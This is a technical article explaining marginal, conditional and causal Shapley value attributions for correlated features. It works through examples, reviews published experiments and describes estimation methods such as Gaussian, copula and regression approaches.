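# Shapley values for correlated and causally ordered features: conditional, asymmetric and causal variants

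## Shapley attribution and the difficulty with correlated features

Shapley values divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its features, which are the inputs to the model. For example, a bank's model might use an applicant's income, age and existing debts to predict the risk of default. The Shapley values for one applicant show how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, starting from the average over all applicants. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as a rule for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the software package *shapr*, trace its use on model predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2010, and its popularity to a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls it "a default tool" for this purpose.

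Calculating Shapley values requires the model's predictions from subsets of the features, such as income alone, or income and age without the debts. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the missing values have to be filled in. The usual ways of doing this lead to the same answer if the features are independent. If the features are correlated, for example because high earners also tend to have large mortgages, these methods can produce quite different explanations for the same prediction from the same model.

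Shapley values are a type of feature attribution, a method that explains a single prediction by giving each feature a number. Every attribution compares the case being explained with some alternative, and much of the disagreement about Shapley values is about which alternative to use. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a linear model that has gender among its inputs. An obvious attribution for a linear model is each feature's value multiplied by its coefficient, which compares the value with zero. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender contributes nothing to his prediction. If men are coded as 1 and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, his gender contributes −10. The contribution changes because zero means something different in each coding.

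### The formula and its axioms

Chen, Covert and colleagues introduce the Shapley formula through a company dividing its profit among its employees. Suppose the company makes 10 on a day when only Ana works, 20 when only Ben works and 60 when both do. If Ana arrives first, she adds 10 and Ben adds 50. If Ben arrives first, he adds 20 and Ana adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives Ana 25 and Ben 35, which add up to 60.

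The general case has n players. A coalition S is any subset of them, and the value function v(S) is the amount that S earns on its own. The list of all these amounts is the game. Player i's Shapley value is a weighted sum over every coalition that leaves i out:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first bracket is a weight that depends only on the size of S, written |S|. An equivalent form, closer to the story of Ana and Ben, runs over all the orderings π in which the players could arrive:

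φ_i = Σ_π w(π) × [ v(i and everyone before i) − v(everyone before i) ], with w(π) = 1/n!

The two formulas agree because |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orderings place the members of S, and no other players, before i. With three players, i comes first in a third of the orderings and last in another third. Each of the other two players is the only one before i in a sixth of the orderings.

To explain a prediction, the analyst treats features as players. A coalition is now a set of features whose values count as known. With all of them known, v is the model's output for the case; with none known, it is the average output. Shapley's theorem is that only one way of sharing satisfies four axioms, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give in roughly this form:

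- Efficiency: the values of all features add up to v with everything known minus v with nothing known.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's value in it is the same weighted sum of its values in those two.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition has the value zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add equal amounts to every coalition containing neither of them have equal values.

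A feature can have a Shapley value of zero even if it changes the value of some coalitions, so the converse of the null-player axiom does not hold. The feature may raise the value of some coalitions and lower the value of others, and *Null importance* (2026) points out that these contributions can cancel.

All four axioms concern the game v, which is easily confused with the model f, and a property of the model need not carry over to the game. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of f = x1 + x2, which is symmetric in its two features. Each feature is independently either 1 or 2, with x1 equal to 2 with probability p and x2 equal to 2 with probability q. For the input (2, 2), the Shapley values are 1 − p and 1 − q. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.1, although the model and input are both symmetric. The symmetry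 axiom still holds because the game is not symmetric, since learning that x1 is 2 raises the expected output more than learning that x2 is 2. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find this result sensible, because a value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual.

The uniqueness theorem is therefore weaker support for Shapley attribution than it appears. It guarantees a single fair division once the value function v is fixed, but doesn't determine which v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi list several published methods that all compute Shapley values but give different results.

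In the ordering form of the formula, a variant can change the value function v or the weights w(π), which need not be equal for all orderings. Efficiency holds for any weights that sum to 1 because, along a single ordering, each feature's contribution starts where the previous one stopped, so the contributions sum to the full difference. Linearity and the null-player property also hold, and only symmetry is lost. Asymmetric Shapley values use unequal weights to restrict the orderings by cause and effect. The choices of v and w(π) are independent, and the shapr package lets users combine them.

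### Filling in the missing features

The choice of value function is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution, in the judgement of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Write x_S for the values of the known features in the case under study, and X_R for the remaining features, which are random because their values count as unknown. The main value functions all have the form

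v(S) = the average of f(x_S, X_R)

and they differ only in the distribution that supplies X_R.

| Value function | X_R comes from | What the known values do to the missing ones |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | p(X_R) | Nothing |
| Conditional | p(X_R given X_S = x_S) | Shift them as far as the correlations in the data imply |
| Causal, or interventional in the causal sense | p(X_R given do(X_S = x_S)) | Shift them only as far as the known features cause them |

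An older, simpler approach replaces each missing feature with one fixed baseline value, such as its mean. Averaging the resulting Shapley values over many baselines drawn from the data gives marginal Shapley values.

The marginal version is simple to compute. The analyst keeps the known values of the case, copies the missing values from a random row of the data, runs the model on the mixture, and repeats. The copied values are consistent with one another because they come from the same row, but they may not be consistent with the known values. Frye and colleagues call the mixture a spliced data point. In their example from United States census data, a person's marital status is known to be "never married" and the random row supplies the relationship "husband", a combination that no real person has. The spliced point lies off the data manifold, the region of input space where real cases occur,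 and the training data did not constrain the model's output there. When features are strongly correlated, much of a marginal Shapley value can depend on such outputs.

The conditional version avoids the problem by drawing the missing values from cases that resemble this one in its known values. A never-married person is then assigned a relationship value that occurs among never-married people. This requires estimating a separate conditional distribution for every coalition of features, and n features have 2^n coalitions, which is over a million for n = 20. A feature can also receive credit just for being informative about other features, even if the model doesn't use it. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault or a merit.

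Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional functions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined their value function as a conditional expectation in 2017, but their proposed estimation method computes the marginal one, as Jullum and colleagues explain. Nearly all the popular software also computes the marginal function.

### Observing a value and setting it

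The causal value function relies on the distinction between affecting a variable and merely being correlated with it, which correlations alone cannot show. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the season, the temperature and the share of hotel rooms in use in a holiday town. Summer brings both warm air and guests, so a causal graph has one arrow from season to temperature and another from season to occupancy. If people book by the school calendar and not by the weather, there is no arrow from temperature to occupancy, but the two still rise and fall together. Season is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlated although neither affects the other. Temperature is a proxy because it carries information about the season, and therefore about occupancy.

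In an example with invented numbers, hotels are 90% full in summer and 50% full in winter whatever the weather, each season lasts half the year, and 95% of the days that reach 25 degrees fall in summer. Someone who observes 25 degrees should expect an occupancy of 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88%. Someone who could heat the whole town to 25 degrees on a randomly chosen day should expect 70%, the average over the year, because heating the air does not change the season.

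The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to keep the two apart. The expression do(T = 25) means that someone sets the temperature from outside, which cuts the arrow that runs into it from the season. With s standing for the season and Y for occupancy, the two expectations are:

Observing: E[Y | T = 25] = Σ_s E[Y | T = 25, s] × p(s | T = 25)

Setting: E[Y | do(T = 25)] = Σ_s E[Y | T = 25, s] × p(s)

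They differ only in the last factor. Janzing and colleagues derive the same pair of formulas for a graph with a hidden common cause.

Setting a variable removes the arrows into it but keeps the arrows out of it. If someone could set the season to summer, the air would warm up as it does in an ordinary summer. Under the causal value function, a known season therefore changes the distribution of a missing temperature, but a known temperature doesn't change the distribution of a missing season. The conditional value function allows changes in both directions, and the marginal one allows them in neither.

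The word "interventional" causes much confusion because it has opposite meanings in different papers. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of a person or a day from the numbers fed into the model, and they apply the do-operator to those numbers. Entering a different temperature into the program changes none of the other inputs, even if temperature affects those features in the real world. On that reading, intervening on the known inputs leaves the missing ones with their marginal distribution p(X_R), so the interventional value function is the marginal one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, also use do(S) to mean that the dependence between known and missing features is broken.

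This usage passed into SHAP, the Python package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work. Its explainer for tree-based models has an option named "interventional", which since version 0.47 has been selected by default whenever the user supplies background data. The documentation cites Janzing and colleagues and says the option treats dependent features by "the rules dictated by causal inference". The program does not account for causes among the features and has no way of determining what they are, although a reader could easily conclude otherwise from that phrase.

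Heskes and colleagues wanted the other meaning, interventions on the features in the world, and chose the name "causal Shapley values" because "interventional" was already in use. The term is still ambiguous. In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey used "interventional" as a synonym for marginal, and in September *Null importance* used "interventional distribution" for the causal kind. The safest test is to check the method's inputs. If they include no information about which features cause which, its values are marginal.

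### A two-feature example

Two features are enough to tell the variants apart. Let x1 and x2 be standardised, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Let them also be jointly normal, which means that among cases with a given x1 the average of x2 is 0.8 × x1, and the other way round. The model is

f = 10 × x2

and makes no use of x1, which is only a proxy for x2. The case to explain has x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. The output is 20, the average output is 0, and the Shapley values have to divide the difference of 20. Heskes and colleagues analyse the same model with letters in place of the numbers.

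The marginal calculation needs four values of v:

- v(nothing known) = 0, the average output.
- v(x1 known) = 10 × the overall average of x2 = 0.
- v(x2 known) = 10 × 2 = 20.
- v(both known) = 20.

There are two orderings, each with weight ½. Feature x1 adds 0 − 0 when it comes first and 20 − 20 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature x2 adds 20 in both positions, so its value is 20. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which gives the same results here, 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 and 10 × (2 − 0) = 20. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proves this formula for independent features, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that the marginal version gives the same answer when features are correlated.

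Even this simple result relies on combinations of feature values that rarely occur in real data. Among real cases with x1 = 1, x2 has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The marginal calculation pairs x1 = 1 with values of x2 from the whole population, and about one draw in 44 is −2 or lower, more than four and a half standard deviations below that mean. A linear model extrapolates to these points without trouble, but a neural network or a large set of decision trees might give almost any prediction there.

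Since the model uses only x2, v(x2 known) is 20 under every value function in the table. The attributions then depend on two quantities, the expected output when only x1 is known and the weight on the ordering that starts with x1. Depending on these quantities, the conditional, asymmetric and causal variants give x1 anything from 0 to 8, and x2 the rest of the 20.

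## Deciding whether to explain the model or the data

Most analysts first have to decide between marginal and conditional Shapley values. In the two-feature example, the model is f = 10 × x2, x1 is only a proxy for x2, and the marginal calculation gives all 20 points to x2. The conditional calculation changes just one value of v. Among cases with x1 = 1, the average of x2 is 0.8, so

v(x1 known) = 10 × 0.8 = 8

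The other three values of v stay at 0, 20 and 20. Feature x1 now adds 8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 4. Feature x2 adds 20 when it comes first and 12 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 16.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for linear models with two standardised features. If the coefficients are β1 and β2 and the correlation is ρ, the conditional Shapley values are:

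φ1 = β1 × x1 + (ρ/2) × (β2 × x1 − β1 × x2)

φ2 = β2 × x2 + (ρ/2) × (β1 × x2 − β2 × x1)

Each line starts with the feature's marginal Shapley value. The rest is credit that the correlation transfers from one feature to the other, so the total doesn't change. In the example, x1 gains 4 and x2 loses 4. If x1 were −1 instead of 1, the transfer would go the other way, and the values would be −4 and 24. When x1 is −1, x2 is normally low, so a high x2 is more surprising and gets more credit.

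Whether x1 should get an attribution of 4 depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the data. The model would return 20 for this case whatever the value of x1. But someone who knew only that x1 = 1 would be right to raise their forecast of the output from 0 to 8.

### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe what a program does with the numbers someone enters into it, which is why they apply the do-operator to the inputs and not to the real features. If someone sets the first of three inputs to x1, the other two keep their usual joint distribution, including their correlation with each other. The expected output is

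E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = Σ f(x1, x2, x3) × p(x2, x3)

where the sum runs over all values of x2 and x3. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, and the same reasoning works for any set of known inputs. It requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world, because the only causal fact involved is that the inputs determine the output.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the model f = x1 and two binary features that are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. When both equal 1, the conditional v is ½ with nothing known and 1 once either feature is known. Each feature adds ½ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets ¼, and x2 receives half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. In the marginal calculation, knowing x2 leaves the expected output at ½, so x2 gets 0 and x1 gets the full ½.

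Sundararajan and Najmi's Dummy axiom requires a value of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. The null-player axiom applies only to features that add nothing to the game v, so conditional values can satisfy the null-player axiom and still violate Dummy. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but conditional values gave credit to the other seven as well. Some of that credit may come from their estimator, which averages over patients who match the case in its known features. If no other patient shares any of the case's values, all features get equal credit, whatever the model.

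The credit that conditional Shapley values give each feature also depends on which features the analyst chooses to explain. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs. They then added body mass index to the features being explained, but not to the model. Conditional values gave body mass index some credit and gave the other features less than before.

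Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that if m features carry exactly the same information and the model uses only one of them, each gets 1/m of the credit. When they added redundant features to a malware data set and kept the detectors fixed, the credit of the features the detectors used shrank at close to the predicted rate. They also prove that the credit of an unused feature can change sign. With two features, this credit is half the difference between the expected output given the unused feature's value and the average output. An analyst could therefore explain the same verdict on the same file with two reference data sets, and find that the unused feature is credited with raising the score in one and lowering it in the other.

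Rozenfeld objects to conditional values on causal grounds. If x1 caused x2, x1 could get the whole 8 that it adds on its own, and x2 would get 12. If x2 caused x1, the values would be 0 and 20. The conditional values, 4 and 16, are halfway between. Rozenfeld concludes that they treat a correlation as causation in both directions, and that analysts should avoid them. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the 4 is supposed to be a causal effect. If the 4 is instead a measure of information, it implies nothing about causation, and each of two correlated features does carry information about the other.

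Marginal values have a causal meaning only for the model's output. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a simpler measure also has a causal meaning in the real world. The measure is the average change in a model's prediction when someone switches a yes-or-no input and keeps the others fixed. A non-zero change identifies a direct cause of the real outcome if the model reproduces the outcome's probabilities exactly, the data reflect the causal graph faithfully, no relevant variable is missing, and no input is a consequence of the outcome. If a direct cause is unobserved, a proxy for it can also produce a non-zero change. For example, a model might predict more drownings when someone enters higher ice cream sales, even though those sales don't cause drownings.

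### The case for conditional values

Two models can make the same prediction for every real case and still have different marginal Shapley values. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, with a mean of 0, and compare f = 10 × x2 with g = 5 × x1 + 5 × x2. For a case with both features equal to 2, both models return 20. The marginal values are 0 and 20 for f, but 10 and 10 for g. The conditional values are 10 and 10 for both models.

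Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, show that a developer can change a model's marginal values without changing its predictions on real data, and can even hide the model's dependence on a sensitive feature such as sex. If d underlying variables determine all n features, the features satisfy n − d equations on real data, such as x1 − x2 = 0 in the example. The left side of each equation is zero for every real case, so the developer can add it to any of the model's n inputs without affecting those predictions. This changes the outputs for spliced data points, and therefore the marginal values. Conditional values stay the same because they depend only on outputs for realistic inputs.

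Features are seldom exactly equal, but strong correlations cause a milder version of the problem. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) proves that if two models are close on real data, their conditional explanations of the gap in scores between two groups of people are close too. For marginal explanations, the proof requires the models to be close on a wider distribution that includes spliced points. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) gives an example in which nearly linear dependence among the features allows many models to fit the outcome well while representing it differently. It also notes that the instability is hard to demonstrate numerically, because training reaches only a small part of the space of possible models. For instance, explanations might be similar among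 neural networks and among tree-based models, but differ between the two types.

A defender of marginal values can reply that f and g are different programs, and that a good explanation should distinguish between them. This is persuasive for an engineer who has to maintain one of them, but less so for a scientist who is using the model to learn about the world and might have ended up with either program by chance.

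The other main argument for conditional values concerns a model that has learned the true probability of an outcome y. Frye and colleagues show that its conditional value function simplifies:

v(S) = Σ p(x_R given x_S) × p(y given x_S, x_R) = p(y given x_S)

The sum runs over the possible values of the missing features. If the model predicts the outcome's true probability, the sum equals the best estimate of that probability from the features in S alone. A feature's conditional Shapley value is then its average contribution to predicting the outcome, regardless of the model's details. Real models only approximate the true probabilities, so their conditional explanations combine facts about the data with the model's mistakes.

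### What the experiments of 2019 and 2020 can settle

Both sides ran experiments, mostly on linear models, small neural networks and tree-based models. Many of these experiments score the explanations against a standard that already favours one of the value functions.

Janzing and colleagues tested linear models, and took the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. In one set of tests they drew features from correlated normal distributions and set some coefficients to zero. In another they picked four measurements at random from a smartphone data set on human activity, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Marginal values had smaller errors than conditional ones. But for a linear model, the attribution they took as correct is the marginal Shapley value, so marginal values could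 differ from it only through sampling error, while conditional values were bound to differ whenever the features were correlated. The tests therefore measure how much the two definitions differ, and give no reason to prefer either.

Chen and colleagues argue that no single value function is right in general. They describe marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data, and test one application of each. In the application for marginal values, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top ten to their means one after another, and recorded how quickly the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster when the ranking used marginal values than when it used conditional values.

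This result is also true by construction, because the log odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features. Setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly the size of its marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking could have done better. The test does confirm that marginal values suit people who want to know which entries on the form most affect the bank's model. It is less informative about what applicants should do, because people who change one part of their finances often change others too.

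Frye and colleagues used a different standard, a feature's share of the model's accuracy. They trained a neural network to judge whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, was older or younger than the median from eight physical measurements. These include four weights and three lengths, which are tightly correlated. A feature's global Shapley value was its contribution to the probability the network gave the correct answer, averaged over the data. One marginal global value was strongly negative, as if that measurement made the model less accurate, while the conditional values were positive.

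An artificial example in the same paper makes the cause easier to see. Its two features can be thought of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, and the outcome is death. Patients with severe disease get more treatment, so intensively treated patients die more often, although treatment slightly lowers the risk at any given severity. Here too the marginal global value for treatment is negative. Frye and colleagues attribute this to the weight on rare combinations, such as mild disease with intensive treatment. But the value is also negative because the model correctly lowers its prediction for treatment, while treated patients die more often than others. A doctor who wanted to know how the model uses treatment would learn more from the marginal value. The experiment shows only that marginal values are not shares of accuracy.

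Frye and colleagues' outlier test judges explanations by a standard that both sides could more easily accept. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature is a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, an outlier detector made of random trees, identified all the outliers. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

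The marginal calculation went wrong because it created outliers of its own. Combining a few known features from a point with hidden value 1 and the rest from a point with hidden value 0 produces an outlier, even when the first five features play no part in it. The forest was right about every point, and anyone asking why it flagged one would want to know about the five features that disagree with the rest. A strict defender of marginal values could still object that the five planted features are a fact about the data, and that nobody checked how the forest used each input. Even so, of all the experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that marginal values can fail even as explanations of a model's decision.

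Frye and colleagues also compared Shapley values with the results of retraining. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had ever taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no features that each recorded the use of another drug. Because there were so few possible combinations, they could sample the conditional distributions directly from matching rows of the data. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and used the accuracy of these forests as the value function for another Shapley calculation. The results agreed with the conditional global values of the original forest. Retraining is independent of the conditional value function because it does not fill in missing features, but it measures how useful the features are to models in general. The agreement therefore supports conditional values as a guide to which features predict the outcome, but does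 not show how the original forest used them.

In their second application, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model whose training sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list, probably because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional values give some credit back to the dropped genes. This test avoids the circularity of the others because the right answer doesn't depend on either value function.

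Elastic net, a linear method that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, recovered the genes about as well with marginal values as the Lasso did with conditional values. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional values with 1,000 samples took six hours on a laptop. The gene experiment is therefore good evidence for sharing credit among correlated features when searching for causes, but weaker evidence that the sharing must come from the value function rather than the model.

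### What later work adds

The disagreement continued into 2025 and 2026. Jullum and colleagues still maintain that marginal values are misleading when features are highly dependent, because the model's output for implausible inputs has little practical relevance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) favours conditional values for much the same reason, for agents that choose actions based on the state of their environment. It also gives little weight to the ignored-input example, arguing that trained models usually make some use of every feature. This is fair for many neural networks, but it does not apply to a Lasso, which drops features by design, or help an auditor who wants to confirm that a model has no access to a forbidden feature.

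Neither choice is safe when features are strongly dependent, as they are in malware detection. Mohseni and colleagues studied detectors that use a program file's headers, text strings, byte frequencies and other properties, all of which depend on how the file was built and compressed. Marginal Shapley values are therefore computed from combinations of feature values that often resemble no real program, while conditional values credit properties that the detector ignores. The researchers recommend using SHAP only as a limited diagnostic and explicitly stating which data distribution it uses.

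*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports on a survey of 77 public data sets. In 68% of them, retraining the same model with a different random seed could change which feature SHAP ranked as most important. The paper also proves that, with correlated features, no ranking can reflect the individual model, stay the same under retraining and put every feature in a definite order. A ranking of a single model's features can flip up to half the time. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. The models f and g above show the same trade-off on a small scale, since conditional values are stable only because they don't distinguish between the two models, as marginal values do.

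Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measure whether explanations help people make better decisions instead of asking which attribution is correct. They compared eight Shapley variants, including marginal and conditional ones, in a study with 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed 3,735 cases, some with an explanation of the model's score and some without. No variant reliably improved their accuracy. Conditional explanations made them more confident, with the odds of a higher confidence rating 1.58 times those without an explanation. For marginal explanations the ratio was 1.11, which is within the margin of error.

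Making reviewers more confident without making them more accurate is dangerous in fraud detection or medicine, which counts against using conditional values to persuade them. However, the comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers trained a model to approximate the Shapley values quickly, and it was less accurate for conditional values. It identified the correct top feature in 80% of cases for marginal values but only 63% for conditional ones, so participants who saw conditional explanations may have been judging a worse approximation. The study also covers only tables of financial, medical and similar data, so its results may not apply to images or text.

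### Matching the value function to the question

The later evidence supports Chen and colleagues' view that whether to explain the model or the data depends on how the explanation will be used. *Null importance* extends this point to feature importance in general and recommends judging each method by the question it is meant to answer. The table applies this recommendation to Shapley values.

| Question | Suitable choice |
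|---|---|
| Which inputs does this program respond to, and how strongly? | Marginal |
| Does the program ignore an input that it is supposed to ignore? | Marginal, together with a direct test that varies the input |
| Which features carry information about the model's predictions in this population? | Conditional |
| Which features help to predict the real outcome? | Conditional, provided the model predicts well |
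| How would the prediction change if a feature changed in the world? | Causal |
| Could the model do without this feature? | Retrain without it and compare the accuracy |

Sarpong and Commey consider marginal values the natural choice for debugging and for finding out how a model works. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* uses conditional values for questions about information, and provides confidence intervals for conditional importance over a whole population. These intervals help a scientist judge whether a small amount of credit is more than noise.

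Shapley values of either kind are a poor answer to the last question in the table, because they average over coalitions of every size. *Null importance* gives the example of a chain in which X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and X3 affects the outcome. Once X3 is known, X1 adds nothing to the prediction, so a model with access to X3 doesn't need it. X1 still gets credit for its contribution to coalitions that lack X3.

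The choice is hardest when the question is about the model itself, the features are strongly correlated, and the model is flexible. Marginal values are the right kind of answer, but they may depend largely on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur, as in the outlier test. An analyst can check whether a sample of the spliced points is plausible. If many are not, one option is a compromise value function that keeps interventions closer to realistic inputs. Computing both marginal and conditional values also helps, if time allows. If they nearly agree, the choice makes little difference to the explanation. If they differ as much as 0 and 4 out of 20, the analyst should state which value function produced the explanation and why it was used.

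## Estimating conditional Shapley values

The conditional calculation was easy in the two-feature example because we knew the joint distribution of the features. With real data, an analyst has to estimate a conditional expectation for each of the 2^n − 2 coalitions other than the full and the empty one, which is 254 expectations per case for 8 features and 16,382 for 14.

Averaging over training cases that match the known values exactly worked for Frye and colleagues' drug data, but such matches are usually too rare. If one of the known features is an income of 41,350, there may be no other case with that income. Matches also run out with coarse features, because ten features with four levels each have over a million combinations. *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2024) divides the alternatives into methods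 that draw plausible values for the missing features and methods that fit a regression to predict the model's output from the known ones.

### Drawing the missing features

On the first route, the analyst draws K sets of missing values from their distribution given the known ones, runs the model on each completed case, and averages the outputs:

v(S) ≈ (1/K) × Σ_k f(x_S, x_R^(k))

If the draws come from random rows of the data, the result is a marginal Shapley value. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* proposes three ways to draw from the conditional distribution instead.

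The simplest assumes that the features are jointly normal. The analyst estimates their means μ and covariance matrix Σ from the training data, and splits both into parts for the known features S and the missing features R. Given the known values, the missing features are again jointly normal, with

mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

where Σ_RS contains the covariances between missing and known features. In the two-feature example with x1 = 1 known, the mean of x2 is 0 + 0.8 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 0.8. Its variance is 1 − 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. When several features are known, the inverse matrix Σ_SS⁻¹ allows for the information they share, so two near-copies of one measurement don't shift the missing features twice.

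Many real features, such as income, are too skewed for this assumption. The second method uses a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes normality only for the way the features depend on each other. It has three steps:

1. Convert each value to a normal score according to its rank. A value higher than 84% of the training values becomes about 1.
2. Draw scores for the missing features with the two formulas above.
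3. Convert each drawn score back to the feature value with the same rank.

The copula can't represent every kind of dependence. For example, it understates how often features take extreme values together, as losses on different loans might in a recession.

The third method assumes no particular distribution and takes the missing values from similar training cases. It compares the known features of each training case with those of the case under study, using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the features' scales and correlations. A bell-shaped curve converts these distances into weights, and v(S) is the weighted average of the model's outputs. To save time, the method keeps only the closest cases that together carry, for example, 95% of the weight. A narrow curve leaves few usable neighbours, while a very wide one weights all cases about equally and gives marginal values again. When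 many features are known, there may be no close neighbours.

These three methods need numerical features, or categories recoded as numbers, whereas conditional inference trees accept both numerical and categorical features directly. The algorithm grows a tree that predicts the missing features from the known ones, using a significance test to choose the feature for each split. It then samples the missing features from the training cases in the same leaf as the case being explained. A drawback is that it needs a separate tree for every coalition.

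A variational autoencoder can handle all coalitions with a single model. Its encoder compresses a row of data into a distribution over a few hidden numbers z, and its decoder turns z back into a distribution over rows. Frye and colleagues add a masked encoder, which receives only the known features. Training maximises

E_q[log p(x given z)] − KL(q(z given x) ‖ r(z given x_S))

where q is the encoder, p the decoder and r the masked encoder. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the full row. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the masked encoder when its distribution of z differs from the full encoder's. Frye and colleagues also add a term that keeps the hidden space smooth. To fill in a case, the analyst passes its known features to the masked encoder, draws a z and decodes it.

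The SHAP package has a faster option for tree-based models, "tree_path_dependent". When a tree splits on a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that took each one. Jullum and colleagues describe this as an often severely biased attempt at conditional values. On the drug data, Frye and colleagues found its results close to the marginal values, except that it gave the most predictive feature more credit and the others somewhat less. They therefore reject it as a way of computing conditional values.

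### Regressing the output on the known features

The second route relies on a property of squared error. Suppose someone has to guess the model's output from the known features alone, and guesses c. Across all cases with those known values, the average squared error is

E[(f(X) − c)² given x_S] = Var(f(X) given x_S) + (v(S) − c)²

The first term doesn't depend on the guess c, and the second is zero only if c = v(S). In the two-feature example with x1 = 1, the output has a mean of 8 and a variance of 36. A guess of 8 has an average squared error of 36, while guessing the marginal value of 0 gives 36 + 64 = 100. Any sufficiently flexible regression that minimises squared error will approach v(S), provided it is trained to predict the model's output and not the real outcome. Minimising absolute error would give the median output instead.

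The analyst can fit a separate regression for each coalition. The analyst first runs the model once on the training data and records its outputs. For each coalition, the analyst then regresses these outputs on the features in the coalition, leaving out the missing ones, and evaluates the regression at the case under study. In the example, regressing 10 × x2 on x1 gives a slope close to 8, which is the correct conditional expectation for x1 = 1.

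The alternative is to fit one surrogate model for all coalitions. Olsen and colleagues copy each training row once per coalition, replace the missing values with zeros, and add a binary column for each feature to mark whether it is missing. These columns are necessary because zero can also be a real value. With 8 features, 1,000 training rows become 254,000, and with 16 features they become 65.5 million.

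A neural network doesn't need the full table, because it can hide the features outside a random coalition each time it processes a row. Frye and colleagues introduced such a surrogate, which marks missing values with −1, a number that never occurs in their data. Olsen and colleagues' version uses zeros with the extra columns, and trains on each coalition together with the set of features left out of it. Their version was more accurate than Frye and colleagues' in most of their tests.

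The two routes differ in when most of the computation happens. With sampling, explaining 250 cases with 8 features and 250 draws per coalition requires 250 × 250 × 254, or about 15.9 million, runs of the model. Regression needs only one run per training row. Fitting the regressions can take a long time, but explanations are almost instant afterwards.

### Checking estimates without the true values

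An analyst can't detect bad estimates by checking that the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average output, because they always do. Suppose an estimator put v(x1 known) at −50 instead of 8 in the two-feature example. Feature x1 would get (−50 + 0)/2 = −25, and x2 would get (70 + 20)/2 = 45. Both are far from the correct values of 4 and 16, but they still add up to 20.

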